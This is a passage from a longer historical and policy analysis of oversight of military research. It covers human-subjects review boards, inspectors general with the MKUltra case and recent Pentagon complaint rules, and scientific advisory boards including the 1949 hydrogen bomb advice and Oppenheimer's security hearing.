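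However, if one of the department's own boards reviews a protocol, its approval also counts as the official's review, according to Michigan State University. In military hospitals and laboratories, the sponsor may then employ both the researchers and the reviewers. From March 2020, the Army, Navy and Air Force moved the resources for their boards to the Defense Health Agency. This put some distance between a board and the service whose research it reviews, but both remain within the department.

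Complaints also depend on the institution under suspicion. If someone alleges that the physiologist broke the rules, her university investigates and sends its findings to the department. Roy Woodruff's own employer similarly handled his grievance at Livermore. Serious breaches must be reported to the central office once an investigation has confirmed them, so a careless or protective university could keep an allegation from reaching that office.

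The 2011 version of the Department of Defense's Instruction required an independent research monitor for studies that posed more than minimal risk, and the monitor could halt a study until the board had investigated. The 2020 version dropped this requirement. The department states on its website, *Directorate of Human Research Protections (DOHRP)*, that every institution must ensure "a culture of compliance". Compliance with good rules protects people, but an official who checks documents is less likely to notice a harm the rules did not anticipate.

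### Soldiers as subjects

Because soldiers may not feel free to refuse a commander, the Instruction forbids anyone in the chain of command from influencing subordinates to take part in research. Superiors must not be present when researchers recruit their subordinates or ask for their consent. Superiors who want to volunteer attend a separate session.

If a study poses more than minimal risk and the researchers recruit soldiers in a group, the board must appoint an ombudsperson, an impartial advocate for the subjects who has no part in the research. The ombudsperson attends the recruitment session and checks that the researchers follow the approved script and make clear that participation is voluntary. Soldiers recruited individually or for minimal-risk studies do not get this protection.

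Researchers cannot pay soldiers for taking part while on duty, except up to $50 for a blood draw. This limits the financial pressure to take part, but it also leaves soldiers uncompensated for the inconvenience. Detainees and prisoners of war may not be research subjects, although doctors may in some circumstances offer them experimental treatment for an illness.

A researcher needs the command's approval to run a study on soldiers. If taking part could affect a soldier's fitness for duty, the consent form must advise the soldier to seek guidance from the command before agreeing. The form must also mention any risk that the soldier could lose a security clearance by taking part. These warnings are useful, and a commander has a legitimate reason to know that a pilot may be taking an experimental drug. But a soldier who asks for guidance reveals an interest in the study and may feel watched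 when deciding.

None of this applies when the Defense Department gives troops a drug to protect them and does not study its effects as research. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the Food and Drug Administration let the department give soldiers an investigational pill against nerve agents without their consent. Congress later gave the president alone the power to waive consent in such cases.

### Classified studies

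The Instruction applies to both classified and unclassified research. A classified study on people goes through the sponsoring service's review, and the department's Office for Human Research Protections must give final approval. A military laboratory also needs permission to rely on a university's board. Many universities would not take classified work (Michigan State University accepts none), so the board for a classified study is more likely to come from inside the government.

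In 1997 President Clinton responded to the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments with a memorandum on classified human research. It called for a review board with at least one cleared member from outside the government, and it ruled out waivers of informed consent. It also allowed any member who thought the board had wrongly approved a study to appeal to the head of the agency, and then to the White House science office.

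Including one outsider was a weaker safeguard than the independent panel the Committee had proposed, because the other members could outvote that person. But the right to appeal would have changed Gaffney's situation considerably, because a reviewer who lost the argument at Cincinnati had no established way to take it to anyone outside the university. Appeal matters even more for a classified study, because the dissenting member cannot go to a newspaper.

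### The British committee

Britain's Ministry of Defence has a central research ethics committee (MODREC). Earlier military research showed the need for one. In May 1953 scientists at Porton Down, a government chemical weapons laboratory, put liquid sarin on the arm of Ronald Maddison, a 20-year-old airman who had volunteered for tests. He died within the hour. In 2004 an inquest jury found that he had been unlawfully killed.

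The British Ministry of Defence's policy, Joint Service Publication 536, covers research on people that the ministry carries out, funds or sponsors. A scientific committee first examines the design, and the Ministry of Defence Research Ethics Committee (MODREC) then judges the ethics, whereas an American institutional review board has to consider both. MODREC can demand changes or refuse a favourable opinion, and researchers may not start without one.

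The British ministry appoints the committee, which includes experts and lay members from outside the ministry. In the American example, a university appoints the board that makes the main ethical decision about the sponsor's study. The British arrangement concentrates more expertise in military research, but it depends on the outside members being willing to refuse the ministry that appointed them.

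The UK Ministry of Defence publishes its policy on research with human participants and the procedures for applying to its research ethics committee, MODREC, so outsiders can judge how strict the rules are. They would need the committee's reasons for approving or refusing particular studies to judge how strictly it applies those rules, and these reasons are hardest to release when the research is secret. Like an American institutional review board, MODREC protects the people who take part in research, so its approval of a weapons experiment does not imply approval of the weapon.

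### What boards may not consider

Under the Common Rule, the US federal policy on human-subjects research, an institutional review board (IRB) weighing a study's risks "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy. A university's IRB reviewing a stimulant trial can consider whether the drug might damage a volunteer's heart, but it cannot count as a risk that the Air Force might use the drug to keep crews bombing for three days without sleep.

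In 1981, after a decade of complaints from social scientists about ethics boards, the US government wrote into its rules that boards should not consider the long-range effects of applying a study's findings. The social scientists feared that a board would block a study of race, crime or welfare because its members disliked what the results might be used to support. A board of doctors, academics and a local resident also has no particular skill in predicting how an air force will use a drug in twenty years, and the same knowledge might help nurses on night shifts. Boards at different universities would reach different answers depending on their members' politics.

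The rule also keeps an unelected board from vetoing defence policy. Many people who would want a board to stop a weapons study might object if another board used the same power to stop research on climate or contraception.

The main objection is that the rule treats benefits and harms differently. A board may approve a risky study because the knowledge it should produce is important, and for military research that importance often lies in its use. It is odd that the board can count a drug's value to aircrews in the study's favour but cannot count the harm those crews might do. The argument about prediction is also weaker for military research than for most science. The contract's statement of work describes what the Air Force wants from the stimulant, so nobody has to guess.

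This objection is sound, but it does not show that ethics boards should judge weapons. Their members would need access to secret plans and some understanding of strategy, and they would be deciding questions that voters expect governments to answer for. A better remedy would be a separate review with the expertise and authority to examine a programme's purpose. Governments already do a narrow version of this when military lawyers check whether a new weapon would be lawful, but the lawyers do not consider whether building it would be wise or humane.

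Even without the long-range rule, boards would never review most weapons. A board has authority only over research with human subjects. The contract clause reprinted by AFRL defines a human subject as a living person about whom a researcher obtains data by dealing with them, or obtains identifiable private information. Today the Manhattan Project's plutonium injections would need a board's approval, but the bomb that Leo Szilard petitioned against and the X-ray laser would not.

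Whether research on a surveillance system involves human subjects can depend on the data. If researchers develop the system with identifiable private recordings, the people recorded may count as subjects. If they use simulated data, or recordings in which no one can be identified, there may be no subjects to protect, even though the finished system could be used to watch millions of people.

Some tests that involve people also fall outside the rules. The department does not treat operational testing, in which troops use a weapon under realistic combat conditions, as research on human subjects. It also excludes compliance monitoring of its own networks, and programme evaluations that only the responsible officials will see. The Common Rule excludes authorised operational activities in support of intelligence and defence, and each agency decides which of its activities qualify. AFRL requires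 protocols that use AI tools to provide for the department's ethical principles for AI, but only in studies submitted to it as research on people.

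## Inspectors general and internal audit

An inspector general is an official inside an agency who audits it and investigates complaints about it. Unlike an ethics committee, which sees only the research submitted to it, an inspector general can examine any programme at any time, whether or not its managers have asked for a review.

### Powers of the office

Congress created the modern inspector general offices in 1978 as independent parts of government agencies, to investigate waste, fraud and abuse (Reuters, *'Assault on oversight'*, 2025). The Defense Department got its own in 1982. Under the Inspector General Act, the president appoints the inspector general of a large department with the Senate's consent, and is supposed to choose candidates for their integrity and professional skill, regardless of party. The president can dismiss an inspector general but must send Congress detailed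 reasons at least 30 days beforehand.

An inspector general can demand any of the agency's records and can subpoena documents from its contractors. The office reports to the head of the agency and, twice a year, to Congress. The head of an agency normally may not stop an audit or investigation, but the Secretary of Defense may stop one that involves matters such as operational plans or intelligence if this is necessary to protect national security. The Secretary must explain each use of this exception to Congress. Much secret military research could fall under it.

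Inspectors general can recommend changes but cannot order them. The law bars them from running an agency's programmes, because someone who made a programme's decisions could not audit it impartially. If managers reject a recommendation, an inspector general can try to embarrass them before Congress and the press, which is harder if the report is secret.

### MKUltra and its exemption from audit

The CIA's inspector general had none of these legal protections in the 1950s. He worked for the director, who could ignore his advice. MKUltra, the agency's drug and behaviour programme, shows what an inspector could do under those conditions.

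In April 1953 Richard Helms, a senior officer in the CIA's clandestine service, asked the director, Allen Dulles, to exempt some research from the usual controls. The research was on drugs and other materials that might discredit people, make them talk or control their minds. CIA officers feared that the Soviet Union was ahead of them, and one later testified that they had been "literally terrified" of LSD.

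Helms's proposal to do without contracts survives as an attachment to the CIA's *Report of Inspection of MKULTRA* (1963). He wanted to avoid them because they would connect the government to the work, and because qualified scientists did not want to sign them for fear of harming their professional reputations. The CIA might have inferred from this reluctance that other scientists would find the work unethical, but Helms treated it as a paperwork problem.

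On 13 April, Dulles agreed to let the Technical Services Division, which ran the research, spend 6 percent of its research budget without contracts or regular audits. The division's own officers certified that the work was satisfactory and kept the supporting papers. A man died before the auditors won back limited access, which they did within a year.

### Frank Olson's death

On 19 November 1953 two of the division's officers, Sidney Gottlieb and Robert Lashbrook, put LSD in a bottle of Cointreau at a meeting of CIA and Army scientists in a Maryland cabin. About twenty minutes after everyone had finished drinking, they told the others. Frank Olson, an Army expert on biological weapons, became depressed and showed signs of paranoia. His superior and Lashbrook took him to a New York allergist who had security clearance and experience with LSD but no degree in psychiatry. Early on 28 November,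 Olson fell to his death from a tenth-floor hotel window. The CIA helped his family get death benefits but did not tell them about the LSD.

The Church Committee's *Foreign and Military Intelligence* (1976), the report of a Senate investigation led by Frank Church, gives the fullest account of what followed inside the agency. The CIA's general counsel complained of a "very casual attitude" among the officers responsible and called their failure to take precautions "culpable negligence". Gottlieb had also gone ahead without approval from the head of the clandestine service, although a memorandum required it for any use of LSD.

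In February 1954 Dulles signed letters criticising Gottlieb and the officer who had approved the experiment. A messenger took the letters to the two men, who read them and gave them back. The deputy director instructed Helms to tell them that the letters were "not reprimands" and that nothing would go in their personnel files. The Church Committee found no apparent effect on their careers.

The inspector general reviewed a report on another MKUltra project on the date of those letters. In the report, the same officers stated that one purpose of the project was to observe "unwitting persons being questioned after having been given a drug". The project continued for nine more years.

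### The surveys of 1957 and 1963

Agents of the Bureau of Narcotics, working for the CIA, ran the tests. An agent might meet someone in a bar, invite them to an apartment and slip LSD into their drink, while CIA staff watched through a one-way mirror. No doctor was present. Some people were ill for hours or days, and at least one went to hospital. The agents could follow up only with guarded questions, because direct ones might have revealed the test.

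The inspector general surveyed the division in 1957, but his report did not mention these tests, apparently because nobody had told his team about them. He described the division's other work as "unethical and illicit" and advised concealing it from the American public as well as from foreign enemies. He also called it "completely unrealistic" to give the CIA's medical staff authority over the use of drugs in operations.

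In the spring of 1963 one of the inspectors, John Vance, came across the tests during another survey of the division. There was only one copy of the inspector general's report, dated 26 July. In it he explained that a routine inspection had been impossible because only two people fully understood the programme, most of what they knew was unwritten, and the division kept no records of how it planned or approved the covert tests.

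He recommended that the CIA stop testing drugs on unwitting people in the United States. Although he noted that the tests endangered citizens' rights, he based the recommendation on "the risk of serious damage to the Agency" if the public found out. He added that the programme could continue without tests on Americans. Some testing on foreigners was already taking place, and he thought undercover officers abroad were better placed to do it. This is hard to reconcile with one of the rules he proposed, which would have confined all testing to accredited research institutions.

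In 1960 Gottlieb reviewed eight years of the CIA's work and found only nine operations that had used disabling drugs, and no effective truth serum or knockout pill. He also reported that some officers refused to use the drugs because they had "basic moral objections". The inspector general listed these objections among the reasons the drugs were seldom used, alongside technical faults and training problems. He expected technical advisers in the field to help officers appreciate what the drugs could do. He treated the moral objections as an obstacle to using the drugs and did not ask whether the officers were right.

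### How the tests stopped

Helms, by then head of the clandestine service, resisted. In May 1963 he told the inspector general that the testing would continue because he had briefed the new director, John McCone, who had "indicated no disagreement". McCone later testified that he was unsure whether anyone had discussed the tests with him, and that nobody had described them clearly enough to alarm him.

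The CIA suspended the tests after the inspector general's report. In December Helms argued for resuming them, saying that only tests on unwitting people would be realistic because the real targets would be unwitting. The deputy director, the inspector general and the agency's executive director opposed him. Helms tried again in November 1964, warning of Soviet advances, though he admitted that "we have no answer to the moral issue". He asked McCone either to restart the tests or to cancel them for good. McCone did neither, and the suspension continued. MKUltra's budget shrank each year until the programme ended in the late 1960s.

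The audit stopped the tests in the United States, against the wishes of one of the CIA's most powerful officials, and brought tighter controls. But the agency did not discipline anyone or inform the people it had drugged, and its general counsel learned of the tests only in the 1970s.

The Church Committee blamed the long delay mainly on the 1953 exemption and the missing paperwork, which had left the most sensitive projects with the weakest supervision. It thought the tests might have ended in 1957 if the inspector general had known about them, since he strongly opposed them in 1963 as executive director. That is plausible, but his office had received the memorandum on unwitting subjects in 1954, three years before the survey. In both surveys, the inspectors also put the agency's reputation first, and an inspector with that priority could leave an abuse alone as long as it seemed likely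 to stay secret.

### The destroyed files and the Senate inquiries

In January 1973, Gottlieb and Helms, by then the CIA's director, were both about to retire. Helms agreed that Gottlieb should destroy the MKUltra files. He later said he wanted to spare the outsiders who had helped the CIA from questions and embarrassment. One of Gottlieb's assistants protested that nobody would be able to reconstruct the research. Without the files, the CIA also could not find the people it had tested to offer them medical help.

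The inspector general's report survived and contained most of what was known about the programme when the Church Committee and a Senate health subcommittee under Edward Kennedy investigated in 1975. Providing this record may have been the audit's most lasting achievement, because the committees would otherwise have had to rely largely on the memories of the people responsible.

Until 1977, the CIA believed that all its MKUltra files on behaviour modification had been destroyed. That year, an employee answering freedom-of-information requests found seven surviving boxes, mostly of financial papers that a budget office had stored separately. Stansfield Turner, the new director, described them at a Senate hearing, printed as *Project MKULTRA, the CIA's Program of Research in Behavioral Modification* (Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, 1977). The papers covered 149 projects, at least six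 of which had involved unwitting subjects. Senator Kennedy said that 86 universities and other institutions had taken part, compared with the 30 or so that the CIA had acknowledged two years earlier. In a letter to the committee's chairman that December (CIA, 1977), Turner was still discussing whether it would be practical to trace the people drugged without their knowledge.

### A complaint to the Defense Department today

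The inspectors who reviewed MKUltra found the covert tests without a complaint. The Defense Department's inspector general also runs a hotline so that insiders can report problems directly. An engineer at an Army laboratory could use it, for example, if she believed that her supervisor had left failed trials out of a report on a new sensor.

Hotline staff first decide whether the complaint is within the office's remit and detailed enough to pursue. They may then refer it to the Army, whose own inspector general would investigate and report back. Referral spares the central office from handling every complaint in a huge department, but it also returns the engineer's complaint to the service that employs her supervisor. The central office is more likely to investigate a complaint itself if the case involves a senior official or retaliation.

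Investigators then collect documents, interview witnesses and decide whether the evidence supports each allegation. If it does, they call the allegation substantiated and send their report to officials who, unlike the inspector general, can correct the test results or discipline the supervisor.

If a supervisor transfers an engineer after she complains, investigators must determine whether the law protects her disclosure, whether he knew about it, and whether he would have transferred her anyway. The last question is usually the hardest, because a manager can almost always offer another reason for the transfer. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) gives contact details for a coordinator who handles protection from retaliation.

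A list published by the DoD Office of Inspector General (2026) includes two recent cases. In one, a government official allegedly told a contractor to remove an employee from a contract after the employee made disclosures about the official to Navy investigators. The other concerned Major General Antonio Aguto, who had commanded the American group organising military aid to Ukraine. The office received three anonymous complaints about him between 20 and 24 May 2024, opened an investigation on 6 June and listed its report 21 months later, on 12 March 2026.

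The DoW (formerly DoD) Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to the Congress* (2026) covers October 2025 to March 2026, when the office concluded 15 administrative investigations. The published summary combines investigations of misconduct by senior officials, retaliation, and restrictions on service members in that total. It does not give the number of complaints received or upheld, so an engineer deciding whether to report her supervisor could not use it to estimate her chances.

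The summary gives more space to money. The office claims to have returned $9.88 to the government for every dollar spent on oversight, and counts $1.3 billion in potential savings. Such figures help defend the office's budget, but they leave out complaints that save no money, such as one about missing consent in a cheap experiment.

### The dismissals of January 2025

President Trump dismissed at least 17 inspectors general within days of returning to office, including Robert Storch at the Defense Department. MS NOW's *The ugly motivation behind the White House's war against inspectors general* (2025) puts the number at 18 or more. In September 2025 a federal judge ruled the dismissals unlawful because Trump had not given Congress the required notice and reasons. She declined to reinstate the plaintiffs, partly because he could give notice and dismiss them again. The notice rule gives Congress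 time to protest a dismissal but not the power to block it.

That same month the White House blocked money that Congress had approved for the council that coordinates 72 inspectors general. Two Republican senators, Chuck Grassley and Susan Collins, demanded an explanation. Over the following six months, the council's chair still assigned new work to the Pentagon's inspector general, by then Platte Moring.

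### Hegseth's complaint rules

On 30 September 2025 Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth told several hundred senior officers that the inspector general process had been "weaponized" and had put "complainers, ideologues and poor performers in the driver's seat". The same day he ordered the secretaries of the Army, Navy and Air Force to work with the department's inspector general on new rules. Nextgov's *Hegseth, Vought actions heighten fears about continued inspector general independence* (2025) and MeriTalk describe the main ones:

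- Staff must assess a complaint's credibility within seven days, and the services are to explore using AI, with human oversight, to meet the deadline.
- They must dismiss complaints they find not credible, including those filed more than a year after the event or without new evidence.
- The complainant, the person accused and that person's commander must get an update every 14 days.
- The services must identify and manage people who repeatedly submit complaints that are frivolous, knowingly false or lack credible evidence.

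According to ABC Audio's *What Hegseth's policy memos say about hazing, harassment in the military* (2025), the deadline is seven business days.

The department argues that weak complaints can do harm. Hegseth had earlier said the same of equal-opportunity complaints, noting that an officer under investigation cannot be promoted, take command or move to a new post, as Joint Base San Antonio reported. He also argued that quicker decisions would limit the damage from false claims and improve readiness. Some current and former officials told Reuters that people in the military use complaints to settle scores. Faster handling could also help honest complainants, since 21 months is a long time to wait for an answer while working for the person they have accused.

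Critics doubt that the rules will give complaints a fair hearing. An anonymous defence official, quoted in an article reposted by Tully Legal, saw "a hostility to a complex process" in them. According to the article, the services might reject more cases to meet the deadline, and writing fortnightly updates could leave staff less time to investigate. House Oversight Democrats objected that Hegseth had offered no evidence that anyone had weaponised the office. He also had a personal interest, because the office was investigating him at the time.

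The sharpest dispute is about anonymity. In his speech Hegseth promised "No more anonymous complaints", according to Air University. AP's *As Hegseth orders changes to the Pentagon watchdog* reported that he had ordered the inspector general to identify everyone who complains. Even without such an order, his definition of credible evidence as "attributable or corroborated information" makes anonymous tips, like the three that started the Aguto investigation, easier to dismiss. Former military lawyers told Task & Purpose that the definition could hamper investigations that start from such tips.

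For research, the time limits may matter as much. Staff can probably tell within seven days whether an allegation of drunkenness is worth pursuing, but it would be harder to judge whether someone has misreported a laser test, especially if the data are secret and few people understand them. Scientific complaints also tend to come late, because it can take years to see that a claim was wrong. Roy Woodruff filed his grievance at Livermore more than three years after the first of the letters he objected to. He worked for a university, so the new rules would not have applied to him, but a one-year limit would have excluded much of what he had to report.

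### What the office has done since

The inspector general continued to examine powerful people. In December 2025 the DoD Office of Inspector General (2025) published an evaluation of Hegseth's use of the messaging app Signal for official business, which found that he had broken department policy by sending non-public information from a personal phone.

In February 2026 the DoD Office of Inspector General completed a joint evaluation of how the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images, had integrated Maven. Maven is the Pentagon's AI system for finding objects and potential targets in such data. The office lists the report as classified, with no redacted version (DoD Office of Inspector General, 2026). An engineer who had worked on Maven but no longer held a clearance could not find out whether the evaluators had noticed a problem that worried her.

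On 20 November 2026 the office announced an audit of how the department awards contracts, loans and investments, including some for what it called "super intelligence". According to RedState's *The Pentagon Has Flunked Nine Straight Audits* (2026), Democratic lawmakers requested the audit after the Washington Post reported that companies with ties to Trump's sons had received $3.2 billion from the Pentagon. The auditors will check for improper influence and leaks of non-public information. They have not accused any company, and they said limited resources had restricted the audit's scope.

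Ten days later, GAO reported a similar weakness in the department's own financial controls. IBTimes UK's *Pete Hegseth Urged To Grant Fraud Crackdown Powers* reports that GAO found no document giving the Pentagon's comptroller the power to make the Army, Navy and Air Force follow financial policy. A board that oversees the department's finances had been inactive since September 2025. GAO urged Hegseth to give the officials in charge "unambiguous authority". The department partly agreed with two of GAO's three recommendations and rejected the third.

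## Scientific advisory boards

Governments ask advisory boards whether a new weapon will work and whether the country should want one. An inspector general can find out whether managers broke the rules but is not meant to judge either question. The boards are panels of experts who advise the sponsor and have no power to decide. Many members hold clearances, but most earn their living elsewhere and so depend less on the sponsor than its own staff do.

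### What makes a board independent

A board's independence depends on who appoints it, who frames its question, who may publish its answer, and whether the sponsor has to reply. The same factors matter for the ethics panels that now advise defence ministries on AI.

Whoever appoints a board can usually dismiss it. *Arms Control Panel Dismissed*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists, reports that George W. Bush's administration dismissed the whole panel that advised the State Department on the technical side of arms control. The Union is a campaign group, and its source was the panel's chair, the physicist Richard Garwin. A new government may reasonably want advisers it trusts, but if it replaces all of them at once, it also loses the people who remember why earlier ideas failed.

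Whoever sets an advisory board's question can largely determine its advice. If an agency asks how to build a missile defence, a panel that sticks to the question will not discuss whether to build one. A narrow question can be sensible, since engineers have no special authority on foreign policy, but the agency can then present the panel's technical advice as support for the whole programme.

In 1969, Garwin had also led a panel that reviewed the supersonic transport, a planned American airliner, for President Nixon. The panel recommended that the government stop paying for it. When Representative Henry Reuss asked about the report, Nixon's science adviser, Lee DuBridge, replied that the White House would not release it and that it was wrong to think it "highly critical". *Advice and Dissent*, a 1974 book by the physicists Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel, concludes that DuBridge evidently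 meant to deceive Reuss. The report became public in 1971, after a lawsuit.

Sponsors have a reason to keep advice private. The Scientist's *Mr. President, What About...?* describes the dilemma of presidential science advisers, whose advice is useful only if it stays confidential but whose authority comes from public trust in their expertise. A president who expects advisers' doubts to appear in the newspapers may stop consulting them.

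Sponsors can usually ignore advice without explaining why. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 makes one exception. Within a year after a presidential committee submits a public report, the president must tell Congress what he proposes to do or why he will do nothing. This requirement does not apply to secret reports.

### The hydrogen bomb advice of 1949

In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) asked its General Advisory Committee whether the United States should respond with an "all-out" effort to build the "super", or hydrogen bomb. By law, the president appointed the committee's nine members to advise on scientific and technical matters, and J. Robert Oppenheimer was its chairman. Eight members met in Washington on 29 and 30 October and heard from diplomats, intelligence staff and military leaders. The ninth, the chemist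 Glenn Seaborg, was in Europe.

The General Advisory Committee (1949) explained the physics before giving its opinion. An atomic bomb releases energy by splitting heavy nuclei. The proposed hydrogen bomb, known as the super, would use an atomic bomb to heat deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, until its nuclei fused. Because deuterium is hard to ignite, the designers would almost certainly need tritium, another form of hydrogen that ignites more easily, to set it off. Only a full test could show whether a design worked, and the designers might need many tests. Even so, the members thought a determined effort had a "better than even chance" of producing the weapon within five years.

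Once the designers had solved ignition, they could make the explosion as large as they liked by adding more deuterium, which was cheap. The committee expected that a bomb small enough to fit in an aircraft would be hundreds of times as powerful as existing bombs and would devastate hundreds of square miles. Hardly any military target is that big, so using the weapon would mean killing civilians on an enormous scale.

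All eight members opposed an all-out effort to develop the "super", or hydrogen bomb, and hoped the country could avoid developing it. In the same report, they recommended more work on atomic weapons for the battlefield, urgent studies of how to produce more bomb material, and support for the "booster", an atomic bomb that would use a little tritium. They disagreed about how firmly the United States should promise not to build the super.

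Six members, including Oppenheimer, DuBridge and the chemist James Conant, wanted an unqualified commitment not to build the hydrogen bomb. In the majority annex they wrote that "a super bomb should never be produced" and that it might become "a weapon of genocide". They doubted that an American programme would deter the Soviet Union from starting its own. They argued that if the Soviets built and used the weapon, America's stock of atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate.

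The physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi used stronger language in the minority annex, calling the weapon "an evil thing considered in any light", yet they left more room for building it. They wanted the president to invite other countries to join a pledge against developing such weapons, and the report describes the minority's commitment as conditional on the Soviet response. They thought existing instruments could probably detect a foreign test, even without inspectors. The pledge therefore relied on the committee's technical finding that a country would have to explode a device to know whether it worked, which would make it difficult to cheat in secret.

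The committee had gone well beyond technical matters. Its members knew more than President Truman about igniting deuterium, but they had no comparable expertise on what would deter Stalin. Still, they could hardly describe the weapon accurately without saying that it would kill civilians, and the AEC had invited them to consider the country's defence as a whole.

Unlike Leo Szilard's petition in 1945, this advice was passed upwards. The AEC's commissioners were divided. They cited the committee's formal advice in a memorandum, printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, and wrote that they could not finally resolve the question themselves. Meanwhile Lewis Strauss, one of the commissioners, lobbied against the advice with the physicists Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence, according to *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, an online history of the case.

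On 31 January 1950 Truman announced that he had directed the AEC to continue work on "all forms of atomic weapons, including the so-called hydrogen or super bomb". He did not have to answer the committee's arguments, and his short statement did not. The committee had asked the government to declassify enough information to explain the weapon and the case against it to the public, but the government kept the committee's report secret until 1974.

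The United States exploded its first hydrogen device in November 1952, so the committee's five-year estimate was, if anything, cautious. It is harder to say whether its policy advice was right. Herbert York, the first director of Livermore, argued in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the advice had been basically correct. Andrei Sakharov, who worked on the Soviet hydrogen bomb, later wrote that Soviet leaders would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. Both could be right if atomic bombs alone would have kept the United States safe while the Soviets went ahead with a hydrogen bomb.

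### Oppenheimer's security hearing

Oppenheimer left the committee in 1952 but remained a consultant to the AEC. In 1953 Strauss became the agency's chairman and told President Eisenhower that he could not do the job if Oppenheimer had any connection with the programme. That November William Borden, a former congressional aide, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was "more probably than not" a Soviet agent. On 3 December Eisenhower ordered officials to cut off Oppenheimer's access to secrets.

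Kenneth Nichols, the AEC's general manager, sent Oppenheimer the charges three weeks later (Nichols 1953). Most were about his ties to Communist friends and relatives and to left-wing groups before and during the war. The most serious was that in 1943 he had waited months to report a Soviet attempt to get information from him and had then refused to name the go-between, his friend Haakon Chevalier. Oppenheimer later admitted that he had also lied to a security officer about the approach.

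Nichols then accused Oppenheimer of opposing the hydrogen bomb on moral and political grounds, claiming that it was not feasible, and continuing to oppose it after Truman's decision. He also alleged that Oppenheimer had departed from his "proper role as an adviser" by having the two annexes distributed to senior staff at Los Alamos to turn them against the project. Oppenheimer was doing his job when he opposed the bomb in answer to the AEC's question, but he would have breached his role if he had shared the annexes for that reason.

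The AEC appointed a three-man panel chaired by Gordon Gray, known as the Gray Board, which sat from 12 April to 6 May 1954. Roger Robb, the lawyer who presented the case against Oppenheimer, questioned him about advice he had given in confidence. Oppenheimer testified that the committee had told the AEC its opposition could not be permanent and unqualified. Robb then quoted the annex's statement that a super bomb should never be produced, and Oppenheimer conceded that the annex opposed the programme itself, not only a crash effort. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* reproduces the exchange.

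Robb also argued that a weapon's designer has no special claim to advise on its use. He cited John Ericsson, who built ironclad warships in the Civil War. But Physics World's *What the movie Oppenheimer can teach today's politicians about scientific advice* points out that Ericsson advised the Navy and wrote to President Lincoln about strategy. A president can listen to a designer on strategy without treating him as the final authority.

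The board unanimously found Oppenheimer loyal, but Gray and Thomas Morgan voted against restoring his clearance. They found, as quoted in Time's *A Matter of Character*, that he had not openly opposed the hydrogen bomb after Truman's order or refused to cooperate. They faulted him because scientists knew his earlier views and he had not announced that he no longer held them. They thought the project would have moved faster with his enthusiastic support. The third member, the chemist Ward Evans, answered that "he did not hinder the development of the H-bomb".

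On 29 June the AEC's commissioners voted four to one to deny Oppenheimer access to secret data. Physics Today's *Decision* (1954) lists Strauss, Eugene Zuckert and Joseph Campbell as signing the majority opinion, while Thomas Murray concurred separately. Oppenheimer's consulting contract was due to expire the next day, so the government could have let it lapse if it had only wanted a different adviser.

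In its majority opinion, the Atomic Energy Commission (1954) based its decision against J. Robert Oppenheimer on "fundamental defects" in his character and on his associations. It acknowledged his right to the opinion he held on the hydrogen bomb in 1949 and stated that neither it nor the Gray Board had attached importance to that opinion. This statement is hard to reconcile with one of the board majority's main conclusions, reported by Time, that his conduct in the hydrogen bomb programme was "sufficiently disturbing" to raise doubts about his future participation.

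The commissioners also cited the 1949 meeting as evidence that Oppenheimer was dishonest. He had called his committee "surprisingly unanimous", but Seaborg had written to him beforehand that he could not conclude the country should not build the weapon. Oppenheimer left the letter out of his report, which deprived the AEC of a dissenting view. However, Seaborg had described his thoughts as tentative, and he did not object when the committee reviewed its advice in December.

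Henry Smyth, the only physicist on the Commission, voted to restore Oppenheimer's clearance. Smyth (1954), in *Decision and Opinions of the United States Atomic Energy Commission*, called the Chevalier lie inexcusable but gave it limited weight because it was eleven years old and nothing like it had happened since. He found no evidence for the hydrogen bomb charges and no sign that Oppenheimer had ever revealed a secret. Officials had known about most of Oppenheimer's associations for years, and the AEC had cleared him in 1947. Since then, his 1949 advice had made him powerful enemies, but the rules had also become stricter and the hearing had produced new details about the lie.

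On 16 December 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the decision. She found that the AEC had broken its own rules in ways that were "material to the fairness of the proceeding", but she did not rule on the merits of the case.

### Whether later advisers grew more cautious

Many scientists expected the Oppenheimer decision to frighten advisers. The American Physical Society's council warned that an adviser whose advice might later count against him could be tempted to make it "politically safe rather than technically valid", as Physics Today reported in July 1954. The immediate reaction did not bear this out. The Federation of American Scientists' *Special Oppenheimer Issue* (1954) reported 492 signatures on a petition at Los Alamos, from more than half of the laboratory's scientific staff, whose own clearances the AEC controlled.

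After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, the US government brought more scientists into the White House. Bridger's *Scientists and the Ethics of Cold War Weapons Research* describes how many elite physicists used their influence to keep pushing for arms control, which culminated in the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. Past and present members of the President's Science Advisory Committee later publicly opposed Nixon's plans for missile defence and the supersonic transport.

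Nixon abolished the President's Science Advisory Committee in early 1973. According to *Advice and Dissent*, its purpose had been to check agencies' recommendations to the White House, which were sometimes self-serving. Guyford Stever, who headed the National Science Foundation when it took over some of the committee's work, accepts in *In War and Peace* (2002) that the members' public opposition was an immediate reason for its end. The abolition showed that a president could get rid of unwelcome advice without questioning anyone's loyalty.

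DuBridge's career fits the idea of growing caution better. In 1949 he signed the majority annex, and twenty years later, as Nixon's adviser, he misdescribed the Garwin report to a congressman. But by then he worked full time for the president, which may explain the change just as well as any memory of 1954. The record therefore does not show a general retreat by advisers. Some probably did hold back, and others may have declined to serve or never been invited, but there would be little record of the advice they didn't give.

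### David Parnas and the missile defence software

In 1985 the office running the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's planned missile shield, set up a panel on the computing the shield would need. It invited David Parnas, a software specialist at the University of Victoria in Canada who had advised the US Navy for years, to join for $1,000 a day. Parnas was willing to do military work and thought defence against nuclear weapons a worthy aim, but he resigned on 28 June, soon after the panel began work. He sent the office a letter with eight short essays explaining why nobody could trust the software.

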